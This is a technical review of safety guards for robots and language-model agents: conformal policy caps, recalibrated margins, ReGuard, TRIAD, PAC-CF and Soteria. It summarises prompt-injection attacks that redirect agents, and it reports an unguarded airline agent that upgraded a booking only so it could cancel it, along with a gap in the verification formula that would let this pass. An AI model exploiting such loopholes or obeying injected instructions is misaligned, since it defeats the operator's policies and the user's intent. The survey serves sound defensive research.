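An agent knows one thing about the shift that it causes, which is how much more often the new policy would choose each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to regulate a new policy with data from an old one. They start from a reference policy whose average loss is already within the limit α. An optimiser then produces a new policy, which may be unsafe. The method caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the reference policy, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

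$$\pi_{\beta}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

The context x is what the agent observes before it acts. The result is the reference policy when β is small and the new policy when β is large. Suppose the delivery robot has these two policies and β is 0.4.

| Route | Reference policy | New policy | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
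| A | 10% | 80% | 4% | 19% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 12% | 57% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 5% | 24% |

The reference policy fails on 2.7 per cent of trips and has an average return of 6.4. The new policy raises the average return to 9.45 but fails on 16.3 per cent of trips. The capped policy fails on just under 5 per cent and returns about 7.7. The cap allows route A only occasionally, as a CMDP would, whereas a mask would rule it out.

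In practice nobody knows the true failure rates, so the method estimates them from recorded trips. The capped policy takes route A 1.9 times as often as the reference policy, so each recorded trip by A counts 1.9 times, while a trip by C counts about 0.4 times. The method also adds one imaginary failed trip with the largest possible weight. A value of β passes if the weighted share of failures, including the imaginary one, is at most α. With equal weights, 19 recorded trips without a failure would give a share of 1 in 20, as in the example with 19 hazards.

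The search starts with a small β and stops before the first value that fails this test. Choosing the most ambitious policy from all those that pass would favour policies whose risk the records understate by chance. The theorem states that the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon ,$$

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069.

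The method can set the first cap without any data from the new policy, and later rounds reuse the records of earlier capped policies. It needs recorded losses but no safety model. It also requires a reference policy that is already safe enough, a mix of contexts that stays the same, and an agent that can compute the probability of each action under both policies. Computing the exact weights takes too long, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

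Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training examples for three prediction tasks, including one about the movement of a robot arm. The learner began with 48 examples and used about ten of them for calibration. The method kept the violation rate within the limit of 20 per cent while the learner's predictions improved, on some tasks more than they did without any control.

In a simulated version of molecule design, a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, some of which broke a hidden rule. Without control, the share of invalid strings soon rose above 80 per cent. Limits somewhat above 60 per cent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. In a third task, finding the highest point of a function, the method stayed below a limit of 40 per cent at all three settings tested, while a standard optimiser exceeded it.

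An invalid string only wastes a test, so such limits are reasonable there but far too loose for a robot near people. Another difficulty is that a robot's action changes what it observes next, so a new policy changes the mix of contexts unless each context is a whole task and each action is a whole plan. A planner that always executes its best plan also gives no useful probabilities to compare, so a designer would have to randomize its choice.

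### Recalibrating after every update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) recalibrates with fresh data and adds a margin for the next change of policy. In its main example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a tube of radius r around it. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan changes how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction.

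In each round, the car drives its current plan many times. Calibration then gives a radius q that would have been large enough for that plan. The next plan will differ, so its radius must satisfy

$$r_{\text{next}}\;\ge\;q+\beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{\text{next}}-\pi\rVert ,$$

where β_T, which has nothing to do with the cap β, limits how much the pedestrian's path can change for each unit of change in the car's controls. The difficulty is that the next plan depends on the radius that the car is trying to choose. One solution is to try different radii and replan each time. The other assumes that the margin is at most κ times the change in radius, for some κ below 1. If q is smaller than the current radius, the smallest safe choice is then

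$$r_{\text{next}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, q is 0.5 metres and κ is 0.5. The next radius is 1 metre, because shrinking by 1 metre gives a margin of 0.5 metres, which added to q makes 1 metre. Without the margin, recalibration would have cut the radius to 0.5 metres at once.

The method needs an initial radius that is already safe, a feasible plan at each new radius, and dynamics in which small changes have limited effects. In return, the guarantee holds for the calibration data actually collected. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of runs with the next plan are safe. This confidence requires a stricter threshold than ordinary calibration. With 200 runs, the method uses the 198th smallest deviation instead of the 181st. The 5 per cent chance of a bad calibration applies at each update, so the summed bound again reaches 100 per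 cent over 20 updates.

In the simulation with the pedestrian, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per round. The radius settled near 0.78, and the rate at which the pedestrian stayed inside the tube met the 90 per cent target. When they recalibrated without the margin, this rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered as the plan stopped changing. It also fell to nearly zero with a radius of about 0.54 from a single calibration. When the pedestrian leaves the tube, the safety proof no longer applies, though a collision does not always follow.

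In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others, with 200 runs per round. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, and the drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. None of the methods compared had a collision, even those without the margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The radius settled even though κ was 0.6 and the proof that it converges requires κ to be below 1/3.

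The 2026 paper applies the same loop to the model error in barrier controllers. In a maze with 17 round obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs in each of 20 rounds. The error stayed within the margin in 66.8 per cent of runs after a single calibration, 87.2 per cent with plain recalibration and 99.8 per cent with the extra allowance for policy changes. Only the last method met the 90 per cent target, and it was more conservative than necessary. As before, all three methods avoided every collision. The worst-case sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the margin can become too large to be useful. A smaller sensitivity can be estimated from data, but with some loss of confidence.

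Neither paper tests a learned safety critic. In principle, the same loop could recalibrate a frozen critic's threshold after each change, using hazards that the planner proposes. This is difficult because the loop assumes that a small change in the radius or threshold produces a small change in the plan. A planner choosing between gaps in a row of buildings may switch gaps when the threshold moves slightly. The margin must cover the whole switch. If no plan is feasible with that margin, the robot has to keep its old policy or collect calibration data for the new route in a place where failures do little harm.

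## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing either messages to people or tool calls, which are commands that make a program search a website, send an email or cancel a booking. A guard is a separate model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect, as a safety filter does for a robot. Most guards can only allow or block an action. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking can itself cause harm. For example, a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the agent refuses to steer.

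### New definitions for old terms

Pandya and colleagues carry the reachability method over from robots, but every term in it needs a new definition.

| Term | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | Web pages, bank balances, what the people involved want |
| Action | A motor command | A string of tokens (words or parts of words) that a program or a person turns into an effect |
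| Dynamics | Mechanics | How websites, databases and people respond |
| Failure set | Collisions, spills | Harmful outcomes, such as an overspent budget |
| Backup policy | Braking or backing away | A policy that writes a safer action |

The failure set consists of outcomes rather than forbidden words. For a shopping agent, the safety margin is the budget minus the cart total, so a $68.50 cart on a $50 budget has a margin of −$18.50, regardless of the agent's wording.

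The agent never has the full state, only a text history of what it has read and done, and different situations can produce the same history. For example, a customer with savings and one about to miss a rent payment may type the same order. The method treats each history as if it matched a single state. The paper notes that a stricter version would require every state that matches the history to be safe.

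### A guard that looks ahead

Pandya and colleagues built their guard, ReGuard, from a small open language model, Llama-3.2-1B. A language model computes a number for every possible next token and normally converts these numbers into probabilities, but ReGuard uses them as safety values. Each value estimates the smallest future margin if the agent writes that token and then does its best to stay safe. The guard learns these values by trial and error in a simulator, using the same discounted recursion as the latent safety filter. Discounting applies only when an action is complete, because the world doesn't change between tokens.

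This kind of training can reduce a language model's output to gibberish. To prevent this, Pandya and colleagues let the guard choose only among the tokens that are most likely under the original model. The usual remedy, penalising departures from the original model, would shift the values, and ReGuard uses their sign to tell safe from unsafe. After training, the guard stays fixed. It allows an action with a positive value and otherwise writes a replacement, much like the switch to a backup policy on robots.

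In the main simulation, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the agent steers left, right or straight ahead using a text description. Training also requires the car to reach the far end, so ReGuard learns part of the task as well as safety. In the first test, each policy drove the whole way.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
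| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two GPT models had no training on this task, and newer models have since surpassed them. The policy trained on safety verdicts is a more useful comparison because it started from the same small model as ReGuard but learned from judgments of single actions instead of from simulated crashes.

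ReGuard rejected only 1 per cent of safe actions. But it accepted 44 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, overestimating its ability to recover.

In the next test, ReGuard supervised three other language models without retraining. Pandya and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard, a text classifier they had retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused, and a moving car can't stop instantly. ReGuard had the highest success rate. Giving the classifier a recovery policy barely helped because it detected danger too late for any recovery, even though that policy reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time when it drove alone.

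The shopping test is much weaker evidence. The agent could remove at most five items from an overfull cart. ReGuard and GPT-4o each ended within budget for seven of eight starting carts, and the original small model did so for five. The test counted only the final total, so it doesn't show whether the customer kept the items they needed.

In a third setting, the guard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The reference policy supplied the correct steering direction, so the guard only had to persuade the driver to follow it. Its advice raised safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The guard gave advice at 62 per cent of steps with the first driver and 72 per cent with the second, and a real driver might well start ignoring warnings that frequent.

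Pandya and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, which is easy to build for a shopping cart but much harder for an agent that writes emails on someone's behalf.

### A guard that asks for a revised plan

Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text that the agent will read. The user's request is still legitimate, so refusing the whole task blocks the attack but also fails the user. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system whose guard can answer "proceed", "update" or "refuse". After an "update", the agent receives a written criticism and proposes a new action. The guard checks up to three proposals before any tool runs, and if none passes, the run ends.

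To train the guard, Sun and colleagues ran agents on 5,288 tasks. They labelled harmless runs "proceed", runs that had followed injected instructions "update", and runs on openly harmful requests "refuse". A larger model, GPT-5.4, wrote an analysis of each run, and the researchers discarded analyses whose decision differed from the label. They then fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on the rest. The guard therefore learns to imitate labelled judgements, unlike ReGuard, which learns from simulated consequences.

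The table shows averages over four agents for attacks that came through a tool's output. The untrained guard is the same model before fine-tuning, run in the same system.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Untrained | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| Trained | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning made the guard slightly worse at stopping attacks but far better at helping the agent complete the user's task. The increase in successful attacks was larger when the attacker's instructions were part of the user's own message: 13.0 per cent succeeded, compared with 5.6 per cent without fine-tuning. An earlier system, ToolSafe, gives the agent only a generic hint to try safer tools. On the agent with the highest attack rate, 10.2 per cent of attacks in tool outputs succeeded and 16.0 per cent of tasks were completed with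 ToolSafe, compared with 6.1 per cent of attacks and 61.6 per cent of tasks with TRIAD.

Letting an agent try again also gives it more chances to get past a fixed guard by accident. This probably mattered little here, because 93 per cent of updates were settled after one revision. The greater risk is an attacker who searches for wording that the guard accepts. The tests used fixed attack templates, and Sun and colleagues leave new kinds of attack to future work. In one test, the guard also increased the agent's average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

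### Pruning that protects good solutions

Some agents use tree search to explore several lines of reasoning. A language model scores each candidate next step, and the search permanently drops those with low scores. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calibrates how far below the best score a candidate may fall before the search drops it.

In the example puzzle, the player must combine 4, 7, 8 and 8 to make 24. Three possible first steps score 82, 80 and 76, but only the step that scores 76 leads to a solution (8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24). A search that keeps only the two highest-scoring steps discards that step, while PAC-CF keeps it if the permitted gap from the top score is at least 6.

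To set this gap, Qian and colleagues run the search without their pruning rule on a set of calibration tasks. A verifier then identifies which candidates led to a valid solution. For each task x, they compute

$$G(x)=\max_{p}\Big[\max_{a\in A(p)}s(a)-\max_{a\in V(p)}s(a)\Big],$$

where p ranges over the decisions at which some candidate led to a solution, A(p) contains all candidates, V(p) contains those that led to a solution, and s is the score. Conformal calibration turns these gaps into a fixed threshold. At the level that Qian and colleagues chose, there is then at least a 95 per cent chance that pruning keeps a valid candidate at every such decision in a new task of the same kind. This covers only the decisions that the original search would have reached, and pruning can lead the search elsewhere.

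The guarantee limits the loss of good solutions but does not limit harm. A threshold loose enough that the search never prunes anything would satisfy the guarantee and let every harmful plan through. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on hazards to limit the opposite error, missing hazards. A designer who wants both guarantees needs scores that separate hazards from good solutions, because otherwise there may be no single threshold that satisfies both.

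Asking the evaluator for more scores doesn't help if it is consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues had a language model choose the next city in 24 routing problems. When the best choice was not the nearest city, the best choice had an average rank of 5.11 whether the model gave each candidate one score or 16. Consistent errors also make deletion harder to justify in their theory. If the evaluator can be off by 5 points on every candidate, their condition for a safe deletion requires a true difference of more than 20 points between two candidates. Each of the two scores may be wrong by 5, and the test has to allow another 5 for each because the direction of the error is unknown.

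PAC-CF's main results all concern task success and compute use. It used 6 to 9 per cent fewer model requests across three kinds of task and five search methods. Task scores rose by 1.1 points when each task was limited to 100 requests. With 500 requests the gain was 0.2 points, which could be chance, and on the number puzzle alone the score fell by 1.8 points.

### Checking plans against written rules

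*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned safety score with logical formulas. One rule requires an airline agent, before cancelling any reservation, to confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. The agent writes its plan as a set of steps and branches. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules, that each tool receives valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the proof fails, the agent gets the reason and up to eight retries. A monitor also checks each tool call before it runs, because the agent may depart from its plan or have only a partly verified one.

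Soteria had no rule violations on 207 tasks with any of the four language models. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without violations, no guard | Completed, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The monitor blocks the same violations that the researchers count, so the result of zero violations follows largely from the design. In a test with a smaller model on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor removed them all. The improvement in completed tasks is more informative. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than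 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes. Soteria shows a blocked agent the remaining steps of its plan, which probably helps it finish the task.

A formal proof covers every branch of a plan, including untested ones, which no learned guard can do. But it assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate, the plan contains no loops, and the formulas express what people want. Dantas et al. report that on one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of only 25 to 34 per cent of descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language. He et al. therefore checked their 98 formulas by hand, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

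In one example from He and colleagues, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, because business bookings qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their formula for eligibility accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class. An agent could apparently use the same workaround and still pass if it looked up the booking again after the upgrade and confirmed that the customer had not flown.

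A learned guard could catch this trick without a rule against it, if the plan resembled manipulative plans in its training data. It could also refuse a customer who only wanted an upgrade. The experiments don't show how often either would happen. He and colleagues tested a language model that judged each action using the full policy text. On the airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, there were 11 violations with this judge and 11 without it. But they counted only violations of the written formulas, so the comparison can't show whether the judge caught anything the formulas missed.

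### No settled meaning for "locally optimal"

A small change to a robot's plan is a small shift in its path, but text has no comparable measure of distance. Changing "delete the copy" to "delete the original" alters one word and may destroy the only good file, while rewording the whole plan may not change what the agent does. A designer could instead define a plan's neighbours as all plans that differ from it by one tool call.

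None of these four systems defines a neighbourhood of this kind or tests whether its plans are locally optimal. ReGuard generates replacement actions one token at a time, aiming for the highest safety value. TRIAD accepts the first revision that passes, and PAC-CF tries to keep some valid solution, not necessarily the best one. Soteria's verifier checks that a plan obeys the rules and can finish, but doesn't compare it with alternatives.
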